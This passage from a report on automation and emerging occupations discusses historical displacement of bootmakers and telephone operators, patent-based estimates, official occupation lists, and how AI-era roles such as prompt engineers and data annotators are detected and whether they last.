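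The thesis applies these data to English bootmaking, which employed nearly a quarter of a million people and mechanised during the second half of the century. About 152,000 artisanal jobs disappeared, while 144,000 new jobs with different skills appeared. A count of total employment in the industry would show a loss of only 8,000 jobs and miss almost all of this change. Artisanal jobs declined in every English county, but the new jobs appeared mainly in Leicestershire and Northamptonshire, so bootmakers elsewhere would have had to move to get one.

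Vipond then linked individuals from one census to the next. Established bootmakers, especially the men, were rarely displaced. The trade shrank because young men stopped entering it. Vipond argues that employers adopted the machines slowly, so some demand for the old skills remained, and workers who already had those skills met it.

The linking could have gone wrong, since a bootmaker matched to the wrong person ten years later might seem to have changed trades. But the British census recorded detailed birthplaces, which helped with matching, and Vipond got the same result with several linking methods. The larger uncertainty is whether other industries follow the same pattern. Still, the case does show that an occupation can lose most of its jobs with few dismissals. Layoff and unemployment figures would then show very little of the decline, and the clearest sign would be a fall in the number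 of young workers.

### Telephone operators

American telephone operators are the best-documented case of rapid displacement. In 1920 AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and operators, nearly all young, white, American-born women, connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Mechanical switches replaced them by letting callers dial numbers themselves.

In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) used AT&T's archives and thousands of local newspaper articles to date each city's switch to dialling. They focused on 2,846 cities with populations of up to 100,000, where AT&T usually switched all customers at once. By 1940, 261 of these cities had switched. Because cities switched at different times, the researchers could compare those that had switched with similar ones that hadn't, before and after the change.

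Autor and colleagues quote a fall of 50 to 80 per cent for local operators in general, but the figure is for women aged 16 to 25. Operator jobs made up about 2 per cent of this group's employment, but turnover was high, so the loss may have closed off a first job for 10 to 15 per cent of the women in the most affected cohorts.

To find out what happened to the women who already had these jobs, the researchers had to follow them across censuses. Many of the women changed their surnames when they married, so the researchers traced them using family trees from the genealogy website FamilySearch. They compared operators in cities that switched with working women of the same age, race, marital status and kind of neighbourhood in cities that didn't.

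Ten years later, the operators whose cities had switched were less likely to be operators and less likely to be working at all. Those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. Some had found other jobs in the telephone industry, while older women in particular had left the workforce. Many women at that time stopped working as they got older anyway, which limits how much of the change the switch could have caused.

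Younger women who came after them did better. Their employment rate did not fall, because more of them became typists and secretaries, at similar pay, or food service workers, at lower pay. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that local wages fell significantly, though their wage data were limited. They tested several explanations for the recovery, including lower prices for telephone service and young women pushing other groups out of jobs. The explanation that fit best was that employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs was in industries that had not employed secretaries before.

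Feigenbaum and Gross call this new work, but by the standard of the census index it is more of an existing kind of work, because "secretary" was already a familiar title. The difference matters for the argument that new expertise saves workers from automation. Here, much of the recovery seems to have come from existing work spreading into more industries. The recovery was also weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression, when employers had less use for these workers.

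The operators fared worse than the bootmakers, and the speed of the change probably explains much of the difference. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, a companion study by Feigenbaum and Gross, found that AT&T took nearly a century to automate call switching because almost everything else it did depended on the operators. But in any one city the change came suddenly, and the women there had little time to adjust. A national count of operators would show a gradual decline and hide these local shocks.

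### Automation patents and existing jobs

Case studies choose occupations that changed dramatically, so they can't show whether automation reduces employment in general. To test this, Autor and colleagues used the patents they had matched to occupations' tasks (automation) or to their products and services (augmentation), but looked at employment instead of new titles. They compared occupations within the same industry over 1940–1980 and 1980–2018, and again used earlier breakthroughs to isolate cause and effect.

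The table gives the change in an occupation's employment growth over a decade when one kind of exposure is 10 per cent higher and the other is the same. These versions compare occupations within the same broad group.

| Exposure and method | 1940–1980 | 1980–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, direct comparison | +0.21% | +0.08% |
| Augmentation, predicted by breakthroughs | +0.52% | +0.28% |
| Automation, direct comparison | −0.03% | −0.20% |
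| Automation, predicted by breakthroughs | −0.28% | −0.51% |

The effects look tiny because they are given for a 10 per cent difference in patents, which is small. Since 1980, an occupation with twice as many automation patents as another has grown about 1.4 per cent less per decade in the direct comparison, and 3.5 per cent less in the one that uses breakthroughs. Over the whole period from 1940, automation patents also reduced employment inside and outside manufacturing.

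The job-eroding effect of automation appears to have grown since 1980, while the job-creating effect of augmentation appears to have weakened. In the direct comparison, both changes are too large to be easily explained by chance. The estimates based on breakthroughs show changes in the same directions but are too imprecise to confirm them. Neither automation estimate for 1940–1980 is reliably different from zero.

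Autor and colleagues warn against a definitive conclusion, because patent counts are better for ranking occupations than for measuring each one's exposure to technology. Ten per cent more patents may have meant something different in 1950 than in 2000. They also took tasks from the 1939 Dictionary of Occupational Titles for the earlier period and from the 1977 edition for the later one. If the later edition described tasks better, automation would seem more harmful after 1980 even if its effect had not changed. But better descriptions can't easily explain why augmentation weakened over the same years, so the shift is probably at least partly real.

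The researchers also studied the wage bill, which is the number of workers multiplied by their average pay, because automation could lower pay as well as employment. Automation reduced wage bills about as much as it reduced employment, which suggests that it removed jobs without cutting pay in those that remained. But shrinking occupations tend to keep their more experienced and better-paid workers, which can hide a fall in pay. The researchers still found no extra loss of pay when they adjusted for age, schooling, race and gender. With the same adjustment, they found that augmentation raised pay slightly.

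We can't tell from these results how many jobs automation has destroyed. The method compares occupations within an industry, so it can show, for example, that machinists lost ground to others in the same industry, but not whether automation made the whole industry grow or shrink. Autor and colleagues mention a contrasting study by Mann and Püttmann, which found that service employment grew faster in local areas with more exposure to automation patents. The two findings are compatible, since an area can gain jobs while its most automated occupations lose them.

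### Where people in declining occupations go

In *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap*, Song, Brand and colleagues (2026) measured recent and expected decline in occupations using the Occupational Outlook Handbook, a careers guide that the Bureau of Labor Statistics has published since 1949 and updates every two years. The Handbook reports how many people work in each occupation and projects the number ten years ahead. The researchers measured recent decline from the change in employment between editions, leaving out changes of more than 400 per cent because these probably reflected new definitions. To measure expected decline, they sorted the projections into growing, stable and declining.

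A declining occupation in this sense may still hire many people. The 2020–2030 edition projected that the number of computer programmers would fall by 10 per cent, from 185,700, but that there would still be about 9,700 openings a year as programmers retired or changed occupations. The label is based on a forecast, which may be wrong. The employment figures come mainly from a survey of employers that combines three years of answers, so a sudden drop would show up late and look smaller than it was. The survey leaves out self-employed people, whom the Bureau adds from another source.

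Song and colleagues then used the Current Population Survey for 2018 to 2024, in which people report whether their current job differs from the longest one they held the year before. They kept only occupations highly exposed to language models, but did not test whether AI had caused any of the declines. About 10.1 per cent of workers in declining occupations changed occupation each year, the same as in stable ones and slightly more than the 9.5 per cent in growing ones.

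The difference is in where they went. The shares of each type of move that Song and colleagues report imply the destinations below. Rows may not add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Previous occupation | To a declining one | To a stable one | To a growing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Stable | 23% | 47% | 29% |
| Growing | 18% | 33% | 50% |

People who left declining occupations were much more likely than others to enter another declining one. Song and colleagues call this a mobility trap and describe these movers as 5.2 times more likely to enter a declining occupation than a growing one. The table suggests that about 1.4 of them entered a declining occupation for every one who entered a growing one. The 5.2 is an odds ratio from a statistical model that adjusts for the number of jobs in each destination and uses people leaving stable occupations as the benchmark.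 It may be a fair measure of how strongly old and new occupations are connected, but it doesn't compare the numbers of people who went to each. More than 60 per cent of those who left a declining occupation went to a stable or growing one.

Song and colleagues counted a move as upward if typical pay in the new occupation was at least 5 per cent higher than in the old one. They estimated that a white worker aged 35 to 56 with a high school education had a 30 per cent chance of moving up when switching between declining occupations, and a 43 per cent chance when switching from a declining occupation to a growing one. The other 70 per cent of moves between declining occupations include moves with little or no change in pay as well as moves to worse-paid work. Overall, people leaving declining occupations were more likely to move up (41 per cent) than people leaving growing ones (31 per cent),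 which doesn't fit well with the idea that declining occupations trap workers. The difference may arise because people in declining occupations started from lower pay.

The pay figures are medians for whole occupations, so they don't show what any individual gained or lost. Because the survey question compares two jobs, the analysis also misses people who stopped working, as some of the older telephone operators did.

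## Finding AI roles before official lists do

The census index can't yet show which kinds of work arrived with generative AI. Other countries and agencies keep their own lists, and China's already includes several AI roles. Job postings, resumes and surveys record new roles within months, but they make it harder to tell a new kind of work from a new name for existing work.

### Official classifications

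US agencies still classify jobs by the 2018 edition of the Standard Occupational Classification. Work on the next edition began on 12 June 2024, when the White House's Office of Management and Budget asked the public for suggestions. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' summary, *2028 SOC Revision*, the request invited proposals for new occupations and specifically mentioned care workers and emergency call handlers. The summary doesn't mention any AI role.

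A committee of federal agencies was due to review the suggestions and send its first recommendations to the Office by the end of 2025. It was still reviewing them that September, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) System Update* (2025). The timetable gives no date for publishing the recommendations, but the final structure is due in 2027, and agencies are to start using it in 2028. If the committee adds an AI occupation, the first official employment figures for it will be for 2028 at the earliest, more than five years after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

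In the meantime, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), published in August, introduced categories that compare occupations by their exposure to AI. These categories apply only to occupations already on the official list, so they can't reveal new ones.

O*NET last expanded its technology roles in 2019. Rawat (2026), in *Noise Is Signal*, searched the O*NET website for "prompt engineer" in June 2026 and got 20 results, none of which described the role. The first was a catch-all category for entertainers and performers. A search for "AI safety researcher" returned the broad category of computer and information research scientists, as well as animal breeders.

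A keyword search matches only words, so Rawat also compared skills. The closest O*NET category to prompt engineering was "Computer Occupations, All Other". Of all the skills found in either that category or the job postings, only 18 per cent appeared in both. In June 2026 the Labor Department asked for suggestions on modernising O*NET, according to NCDA, an American association of career counsellors.

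The International Labour Organization maintains the International Standard Classification of Occupations so that countries can compare their figures. Its categories date from 2008, more than a decade before generative AI, so countries that use it have to count people in AI-era roles under broader headings such as software developers.

China has moved much faster. Its Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security has released new occupations in batches since 2019. The eighth batch, on 9 September 2026, brought the total to 121, according to Xinhua's *China recognizes 11 new occupations as new industries create fresh roles* (2026). The ministry also adds specialties within occupations already on the list. The table shows AI-related entries from these lists.

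| Year | Title | Type of entry |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | AI engineering technician | Occupation |
| 2024 | Generative AI system application specialist | Occupation |
| 2025 | Generative AI systems testing | Specialty |
| 2026 | Embodied intelligence robot technician | Occupation |
| 2026 | AI agent developer | Specialty |

The 2024 and 2025 entries appear in Xinhua's *China unveils 19 new professions* (2024) and *China recognizes 17 new professions* (2025). "Embodied intelligence" means AI that controls a physical machine, and an AI agent is a program that carries out a series of steps on its own. The ministry had announced its plans for 2026 in July, including a plan to list agent developers under an existing occupation (Xinhua, *China set to unveil 12 new occupations*, 2026). One of the 12 planned occupations is not on the final list.

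The process takes months. The ministry announced its 2025 list on 8 May, and Ding's newspaper commentary on the new occupations, *从中国的110个新职业说起*, gives 22 July as the formal release date.

This speed comes partly from the list's purpose, which is to guide training as well as to describe the labour market. Shanghai's labour bureau called for proposals for new occupations in *关于开展新职业征集工作的通知* (2025), which names AI first among the industries to focus on. Industry authorities and district offices forward the proposals, experts assess them, and the city then consults the ministry. A job title can therefore enter the list partly because officials want more people to do the work. In the Xinhua report *新华鲜报丨11个新职业发布 开辟就业新空间*, Zhang and Wang (2026) classify 48 per cent of the 121 new occupations as digital and quote a ministry official who expects a large shortage of digital skills. They don't report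 how many people work in any of the new occupations.

Pay also differs widely between the listed AI roles. The Beijing Human Resources and Social Security Bureau's *技能人才需求目录*, a catalogue of skills in demand, gives median pay of 104,000 yuan a year for AI trainers and 235,000 yuan for generative AI system application specialists. Trainers manage data, set parameters and test AI products. Yet the catalogue ranks the need for trainers as more urgent. An official AI title therefore doesn't guarantee that a job requires the scarce expertise economists expect of new work.

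### Job titles that mention AI

Employers don't need an official code to advertise a job. Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site Indeed's research arm, counted the kinds of job that employers had started advertising with AI in the title. Indeed groups similar postings under a standard label, so "Applied AI Engineer" and "AI Engineer – Urgently Needed" both become "AI Engineer". It called a label "AI-touched" if, in a given quarter, at least five of its postings had "AI", "GenAI", "AGI" or "artificial intelligence" in the employer's own title.

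In the United States, the number of these labels fell from 264 in early 2022 to 159 a year later, then rose to 822 in early 2026. Their share of all labels with at least five postings rose from 2.6 per cent in early 2022 to 8.3 per cent in early 2026. These figures imply a total of about 10,000 labels in both periods, so the increase can't have come from Indeed dividing jobs more finely. The table gives the results for the first quarter of 2026 in the six countries studied.

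| Country | AI-touched labels | Share of all labels | Share of AI-touched labels outside tech |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 822 | 8.3% | 63% |
| Germany | 288 | 4.2% | 59% |
| United Kingdom | 160 | 2.7% | 54% |
| France | 138 | 3.3% | 54% |
| Netherlands | 84 | 2.2% | 58% |
| Spain | 81 | 2.3% | 36% |

These figures measure how widely the term has spread, not how many AI jobs exist. A label counts once whether it has five such postings or 50,000, so a boom in hiring AI engineers would not change the number. The threshold also favours common jobs. Five mentions among 10,000 postings for sales staff could reflect the choices of a few employers, while five among 20 postings for a rare specialism would suggest that the work had changed.

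Many of the 822 are familiar jobs with a new label. Hiring Lab gives examples, including "Physical Therapist (AI Documentation)" and "Real Estate Agent – AI Lead System Included", but doesn't say how many there are. The share of labels outside tech is not a substitute for that count, because some of the roughly 520 American labels outside tech involve unfamiliar work, such as recording speech to train AI models, and some inside tech are old programming jobs whose employers now mention AI.

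The examples also vary in how much the work has changed. The reviewers who compared census indexes counted a title as new if it added a specialism or a method. An "AI Autonomous Truck Test Driver" might qualify, because testing a self-driving truck differs from driving an ordinary one. The estate agent's title refers to software that the employer provides for finding customers. Hiring Lab suggests that some employers may mention AI partly to look innovative to candidates.

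Hiring Lab found three groups of AI roles in several countries: people who advise companies on adopting AI, people who produce or check training data or make content with AI, and people who teach others to use it. These are the most promising places to look for new work, but some of the teaching and advising may be old work on a new subject. For example, a corporate trainer who used to teach spreadsheets and now teaches chatbots may still be in the same occupation.

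### Postings that fit no cluster

Rawat, an independent researcher, tried to avoid relying on fashionable job titles by comparing descriptions of the work. Programs that cluster job postings usually leave out some that resemble too few others, and analysts tend to discard these as noise. Rawat argued that the discarded postings are the best place to look for new occupations, since the first postings for a new role will have few others like them.

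The method has five steps:

1. Collect postings. Rawat gathered 84,988 English-language postings from six sources, in eight quarterly samples from the end of 2022 to the autumn of 2024.
2. Turn each description into an embedding with a language model. The program doesn't use the job titles.
3. Cluster each quarter's postings. A cluster needs at least 30 postings. Over the eight quarters, 12,347 postings fitted no cluster.
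4. Cluster those leftovers again, this time accepting groups of only five. This produced 412 small groups.
5. Score each small group, and check whether it matches a full cluster in a later quarter. Rawat counted a group as having emerged if it did, which happened for 87 of the 412, or 21 per cent.

In the simpler version of the score, six measures on a scale from 0 to 1 count equally:

score = (cohesion + novelty + distinctiveness + taxonomy gap + growth + agreement between sites) ÷ 6

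Cohesion is how similar the group's descriptions are to each other, and distinctiveness is how far they are from the nearest other cluster. Novelty is the share of postings that require skills rare in O*NET, and the taxonomy gap is how poorly O*NET's categories cover the group's skills. Growth is the quarterly increase in postings. The last measure is high if employers on different job sites ask for the same skills, which helps exclude titles that only one company uses.

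Human reviewers checked a sample of 120 groups and accepted 77 per cent of those scoring above 0.75 as coherent emerging occupations, compared with a base rate of 21 per cent. Raising the threshold to 0.80 increased precision to 82 per cent, but the method then found only about half of the groups the reviewers had accepted. High-scoring groups became clusters after 1.4 quarters on average, compared with 4.1 quarters for low-scoring groups.

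The table shows the scores for AI-related groups in the third quarter of 2024.

| Group | Postings | Score | Later became a cluster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt engineer | 118 | 0.824 | Yes |
| AI safety and alignment researcher | 87 | 0.777 | Yes |
| Foundation model engineer | 94 | 0.775 | Yes |
| Agent systems engineer | 63 | 0.763 | Yes |
| Operations for large language models | 51 | 0.625 | Partly |
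| AI tutor | 44 | 0.610 | No |
| AI content moderator | 38 | 0.481 | No |

The score helps draw attention to small roles. Its top four groups would have ranked between 42nd and 68th by number of postings, far behind groups such as software engineers. People still have to review the results, because the "AI tutor" group mixed school tutoring with work on prompts for AI models.

About 19 per cent of the high-scoring groups never became clusters during the period. Some came from a single employer, such as one cloud company's "AI Solutions Architect" postings. Others came from temporary contract work, which grew quickly and then collapsed. A third kind used new vocabulary for the usual duties of a machine learning engineer. This kind is the most troubling for a method meant to avoid relying on fashionable titles, because employers can follow fashion in job descriptions too.

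A bigger weakness is that the minimum of 30 postings is fixed while the samples grow. The first quarter had 8,114 postings and the last had 15,368, partly because Rawat added more sources. A role that made up 0.3 per cent of postings throughout would have had 24 in the first quarter, too few for a cluster, and 46 in the last. The program would report it as a new occupation even though demand for it, relative to other jobs, had not changed.

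Rawat's check on established roles suggests that this matters. The method dates the stable cluster for "Data Engineer" to the third quarter of 2023, and the one for engineers who keep software systems running to the next quarter, but employers had been hiring for both roles for years. The dates are therefore better evidence that a cluster marks when the sample had enough similar postings. Rawat instead presents them as confirmation, because the score had flagged each role two or three quarters before its cluster formed. But the score for "Data Engineer" passed 0.75 in the first quarter, when there was no earlier quarter from which to calculate growth.

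The groups for the AI roles each had 63 to 118 postings, well above the minimum of 30. If those figures describe a single quarter, the groups had been left out for some reason other than rarity, perhaps because their descriptions varied too much. The clusters that confirmed them formed in early 2025, but the samples Rawat describes end in September 2024, so the confirmation is harder to assess than the scores. The best-supported result is that by 2024 employers on several job sites were describing similar AI work under titles O*NET didn't have.

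### Vocabulary and people in resumes

In *NLP Occupational Emergence Analysis*, Nordfors (2026) used 8.2 million American resumes from August 2022 to January 2026 to test whether AI work had become an occupation of its own. Natural language processing (NLP) is the analysis of text by computer.

Nordfors defines an occupation as a shared professional vocabulary and a distinct group of people, each sustaining the other. Web developers, for instance, use the same technical terms and have otherwise similar skills and experience. A fashionable word may appear on the resumes of people who are otherwise dissimilar, so the study tests the vocabulary and the people separately.

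Nordfors drew a random 15,000 resumes for each half-year from those that mentioned at least one of 34 AI or computing keywords. The headline figure of 8.2 million is the size of that pool, while the main tests use 105,000 resumes. A computer recorded which of 364 technical and business terms appeared on each sampled resume.

To test the vocabulary, the program counts how often each pair of terms appears on the same resume. It then shuffles each term among the resumes 200 times, which keeps the term equally common but breaks any connection with other terms. If a pair appears together clearly more often in the real resumes than it does after shuffling, the program records a link. Without this comparison, "AI" would seem connected to almost everything because so many people mention it.

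The 22 core AI terms form 231 possible pairs. In the first half of 2024, 154 of these pairs (67 per cent) were linked, compared with 32 per cent of pairs in the whole vocabulary. By the second half of 2025, 199 (86 per cent) were linked, compared with 41 per cent overall. In both periods, AI terms were about twice as connected as the whole vocabulary. Nordfors dates the formation of the AI vocabulary to early 2024, and the same ratio almost two years later suggests that it lasted.

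The test of the people works the same way but compares pairs of resumes instead of pairs of terms. Nordfors found no cohesive group. Resumes with AI terms were similar mainly because they mentioned general words such as "AI" and "ChatGPT", and specialised tools contributed nothing to the similarity. The small community of AI specialists that existed before chatbots had become harder to distinguish as people in other careers took up AI tools. Nordfors concludes that AI is spreading through existing occupations instead of forming a new one.

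Other evidence fits this interpretation. Nordfors cites a Georgetown University study that found AI work spread across 54 official occupations, and an estimate by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that only about 1 per cent of workers need specialist AI skills. LinkedIn named "AI Engineer" the fastest-growing job title in the United States in 2025, which is consistent with these findings because a title can grow quickly while the people who hold it come from many backgrounds.

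Nordfors first tried the method on two established kinds of work. Web development passed, but narrowly on the second test, since pairs of web developers' resumes were only 1.12 times as likely to be linked as background pairs. Data engineering never formed its own group, however finely the program divided the vocabulary, and its terms ended up with those of business analysts. Rawat's method, by contrast, identifies data engineering as an occupation dating to 2023. Neither result matches the ordinary view that data engineer is an established job.

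A role can therefore fail Nordfors's test and still employ many people. The test is stricter than the census index's standard, so "AI engineer" could count as new work by the census standard without being an occupation by Nordfors's. The census standard is more relevant to whether people find paid work in new specialisms, while Nordfors's test is more useful for deciding whether AI needs its own training courses and career paths.

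The last part of the test is to remove the vocabulary from the data and see whether the people still resemble each other. Nordfors interprets the result in two contradictory ways. In the theory chapter, a group that falls apart without its vocabulary is a real occupation, but in the step-by-step instructions, a group that stays together is one. The contradiction matters less for AI, where the group did not hold together even before this step, but other researchers would have to resolve it before using the method on closer cases.

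Nordfors works in the chief executive's office at BOLD, the company whose resume-building tools supplied the data, and at the Monster Research Institute. Nordfors therefore had access to resumes that other researchers lack, but BOLD has a commercial interest in showing that its data can track the labour market. Most people who use such tools are looking for work, so the data may leave out AI specialists whom employers recruit directly. Resume builders also often suggest wording. If BOLD's tools did so, some terms may have started to appear together because the software suggested them together, which would affect the vocabulary result more than the result about people.

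### New tasks under old titles

All these methods look for new roles, but AI may also add tasks to jobs that keep their names. To find those tasks, researchers have to ask workers.

In the best-known survey of this kind, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard questioned 25,000 workers in Denmark from 11 occupations exposed to AI, in late 2023 and again in 2024. Chatbots had created new tasks for 8.4 per cent of these workers, including some who didn't use chatbots themselves. Some teachers, for example, had to detect homework written with ChatGPT, and other workers wrote prompts or reviewed AI output.

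The figure can't be applied to the whole workforce, because the researchers chose occupations where chatbots were likely to matter. It is also a share of workers, so it doesn't show how much of their time the new tasks took. Some of the tasks may add little to demand for human expertise. For example, checking homework for AI use takes a teacher's time without giving the school anything it didn't have before chatbots. Reviewing an AI's legal summary, however, may let a law firm sell more advice.

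In a newer project, researchers interviewed workers about their days. EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O*NET Database* describes their working paper of 26 October 2026 from Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab. Their process, TaskNet, turns workers' accounts of their duties into a list of tasks for each occupation. Using 2,726 reports from six occupations, they matched 75 per cent of the tasks that O*NET lists and found 79 that it doesn't.

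A task missing from O*NET isn't necessarily new. O*NET collects its descriptions at intervals and summarises them, so it may have left out some of the 79 long before chatbots existed. Researchers would have to repeat the interviews every year or two to see which tasks had appeared since. TaskNet is more immediately useful for correcting estimates of how exposed a job is to AI, since those estimates usually begin with O*NET's lists. If an occupation has many unlisted tasks that AI can't do, its exposure will look higher than it is.

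### Detecting new work from write-ins

The fast sources tend to include too many office and technology workers, and none is a representative sample of the population. Write-ins do come from a representative sample, but the 2026 study by Autor and colleagues could find only the new work that census staff had already listed.

In their conclusion, the researchers propose doing without the index. A language-processing program would track how the write-ins change from year to year and pick out new specialisms directly. They expect this to show new kinds of work earlier, more often and in finer detail than the index does. It would also avoid relying on the Census Bureau's decisions about which descriptions belong together.

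The American Community Survey is large enough to make this realistic. The 2026 study had about 1.7 million workers for each year, roughly one in a hundred American workers. If a program needed 30 similar answers to recognise a role, as Rawat's does, it could use a single year's data to detect a role held by about 3,000 workers nationwide. That is less than a third of the minimum an occupation needs to keep its own code in the public census files. The survey also records pay, age and schooling, so researchers could estimate the new-work premium for AI-era roles while the roles were still new.

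Someone would still have to decide which growing titles describe new work, and brief answers would hide some roles. A person who trains AI models to recognise medical images might write only "radiologist" or "consultant". The survey's question about duties should help with some of these cases.

The Census Bureau's secure system may be the greater obstacle, because Autor and colleagues couldn't run their language model there and had to compare spelling instead. Comparing spelling was enough to match answers to a list of known titles, but it would work less well for roles with no settled name. "Prompt engineer", "AI interaction designer" and "chatbot writer" may describe much the same job, but they are spelled very differently.

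## Whether AI-era roles are lasting

No AI-era role has existed long enough for anyone to be sure it will last, but some have already begun to decline. To judge a role early, it helps to ask whether employers beyond the first few have adopted the title, whether people stay in the work, whether the pay has held up, and whether AI has taken over the tasks.

### Three ways a role can end

Suppose employers advertise 1,000 jobs for prompt engineers one year and 100 three years later. AI may have taken over the tasks, so that models now write most of their own prompts. The skill may have spread, so that marketers and programmers now write the prompts themselves. Or employers may have renamed the job, so that the same people now do the same work as "AI engineers".

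The count of titles falls by 90 per cent in all three cases, but the consequences for workers are very different. If AI took over the tasks, people have lost paid work. If the skill spread, the work continues but specialists lose the extra pay they earned when the skill was scarce. If the title was a label, workers have lost only the name. Researchers need evidence beyond title counts to tell these cases apart.

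| How the role ended | Ads for the title | Ads for other jobs that ask for the skill | Hours people spend on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI took over the tasks | Fall | Fall, or never rise | Fall |
| The skill spread into other jobs | Fall | Rise, then may fall once employers take it for granted | Hold steady or rise |
| The title was only a label | Fall | Little change | No change |

The third column can mislead too, because employers stop asking for a skill once they assume everyone has it. According to Walla's *כולם למדו לכתוב פרומפטים* (2026), an Israeli news report on a study by the software company Workday, demand for basic AI skills in job ads fell 25 per cent within months, while demand for people who can really work with AI jumped. The fall could mean that basic skills had become universal or that employers had found them less useful than expected.

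Companies can also abolish job titles without abolishing the work. *AI is rewriting the rules of job titles* (Grainger, 2026) reports that the advertising group WPP until recently had 55,000 job titles for roughly 100,000 employees. After mapping what people did each day, WPP replaced these with 600 broader roles, which cover 85 per cent of its workforce. Anyone counting titles would conclude that almost every kind of work at WPP had vanished. The figures come from Josh Bersin, whose firm advises companies on human resources, and WPP was looking for productivity gains, so some of the work may have changed as well. Still, with more than one title for every two employees, WPP was not using titles to mark distinct kinds of expertise.

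### Prompt engineers

Prompt engineer, the best-known AI-era job title, rose and faded within about two years. In early 2023 the AI company Anthropic advertised a prompt engineering job with a salary range that reached $335,000, as Stetskov (2026) recounts in *Nobody Remembers the Last Future*. Searches for the role on Indeed climbed from 2 per million in January 2023 to 144 per million that April, then settled at 20 to 30, according to Wall Street Journal figures summarised by the trade publication People Matters. The later level is still at least ten times the January 2023 level. However, searches measure job seekers' curiosity, which headlines about huge salaries can raise without any employer hiring.

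Job seekers lost interest in this particular title but kept searching for AI jobs in general. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) found that searches for AI roles roughly tripled in the months after ChatGPT's launch and then levelled off for about a year. They surged from mid-2024, dipped, and surged again in early 2025.

*Prompt Engineer* (Vu and Oppenlaender, 2025) counted LinkedIn job ads for five exact titles, collected from 60 countries on 7 April 2025. Of the 20,662 ads left after removing duplicates, 72 were for prompt engineers. The other four titles were established roles, and the least advertised of them, machine learning engineer, had 1,958 ads.

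Vu and Oppenlaender argue that the role had its best chance at that time, because people still wrote prompts by hand and AI agents that could do it for them became practical for everyday use only late that year. They also found that the 72 ads asked for a different mix of skills than ads for the other four roles, with more emphasis on communication and language models. They conclude from this mix and the rarity of the ads that prompt engineering is a skill useful in many professions and not a profession of its own.

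That conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a new occupation would also be rare and distinct. A single day's postings can't show whether a role is growing or shrinking, and Vu and Oppenlaender leave the question of whether demand has since fallen to later snapshots. Rawat's clusters of similar job ads illustrate the problem. Rawat uses them to date prompt engineering as a stable occupation to early 2025, when Crouse (2025), in *Forget Prompt Engineering*, repeated the Wall Street Journal's verdict that the job was "basically obsolete". Both claims can be true, because a cluster needs only 30 similar postings.

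Vu and Oppenlaender's data provide better evidence that other jobs absorbed the skill. Ads for prompt engineers listed "prompt engineering" as a skill 47 times, while ads for the four established roles listed it 285 times, about six in seven of all mentions. But 285 mentions in more than 20,000 ads is about 1.4 per cent, so most ads for data jobs in April 2025 did not yet list the skill by name. Vu and Oppenlaender also left out ads for AI engineers, the role most likely to have taken over the work, so they probably missed a good part of the shift.

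Employers' statements are consistent with this. Allison Shrivastava, an economist at Indeed cited by TechSpot, thinks companies have usually made prompt engineering part of jobs such as machine learning engineer or automation architect. A Microsoft survey asked 31,000 workers in 31 countries which new roles their companies were considering. Prompt engineer came second from last, according to Korn Ferry's *The Hottest Job of the Year Goes Cold*.

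AI has since taken over some of the tasks as well. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, said in June 2026 that the job now consisted of writing loops, programs that prompt the model automatically. In at least one case, the title seems to have been a label for a different kind of work. Vu and Oppenlaender mention a "Senior Prompt Engineer" whom Britain's AI Safety Institute wanted to hire in July 2024, at £65,000 to £135,000, to join its evaluations team and find out what advanced models could do. Employers now often call similar work evaluation, so the title could disappear while the work grows.

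Prompt engineering has therefore ended in all three ways, though the evidence is best for the spread of the skill. The job title still exists at the lower end of the pay scale. Programmez!'s *Prompt Engineer fait de la résistance* (2026) reports salary figures from the French recruiter Silkhom, based on permanent placements between 2019 and 2026. Prompt engineers earned €49,700 on average, the lowest of the twelve AI and data roles in the article, compared with €60,600 for AI engineers and €85,400 for people who keep language models running in production. These averages can't show whether pay fell, and Anthropic's salary range was never typical. But the averages suggest that French employers don't treat prompting as scarce expertise. Nobody seems to have tracked what the first prompt engineers did next.

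### Data annotators and AI trainers

Data annotators label, write or grade the examples that AI models learn from. They are the largest AI-era role by headcount. LinkedIn's *Building a Future of Work That Works* (2026) estimates that employers worldwide created 1.3 million AI jobs between 2023 and 2025, and that 774,000 of them, or 59 per cent, were for annotators.

The work has changed a great deal in that time. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on a Chinese news site, describes how companies such as Scale AI and Surge AI first hired thousands of people to write sample answers and rate chatbots' replies. This made the chatbots sound clever without making them reliable. Programming improved faster because a computer can check whether code runs, but there is no such test for a financial analysis or an advertisement. AI developers therefore began paying professionals to write detailed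 criteria for good work in their own fields.

Rates for these experts were still high in late 2026. In October, recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). A month later, Malone's *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (2026) reported offers of $100 an hour or more for specialised professionals. Median advertised pay for annotators was much lower in 2026, at $51,000 a year, or about $25 an hour for full-time work, according to LinkedIn data in Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026).

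High hourly rates don't produce a high income if people work few hours. Mercor is one of the largest suppliers of expert trainers. *When you go from $2 million a month* (Brazeal and Shimozawa, 2026), written by two Mercor engineers, reported in May 2026 that the company pays more than $2 million a day to more than 30,000 contractors who are active each week. That is about $470 a week each. Average pay is $95 an hour, according to Ben's Bites' summary of a Financial Times profile, so the average contractor works about five hours a week. Together, the contractors do the work of roughly 3,700 full-time jobs.

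This calculation is rough because it combines rounded figures from two sources and doesn't distinguish people who work all week from people who log in for an hour. But it shows that a headcount can make this kind of work look about eight times as large as it is. LinkedIn's 774,000 may also overstate the amount of work, if many of those annotators work only a few hours a week.

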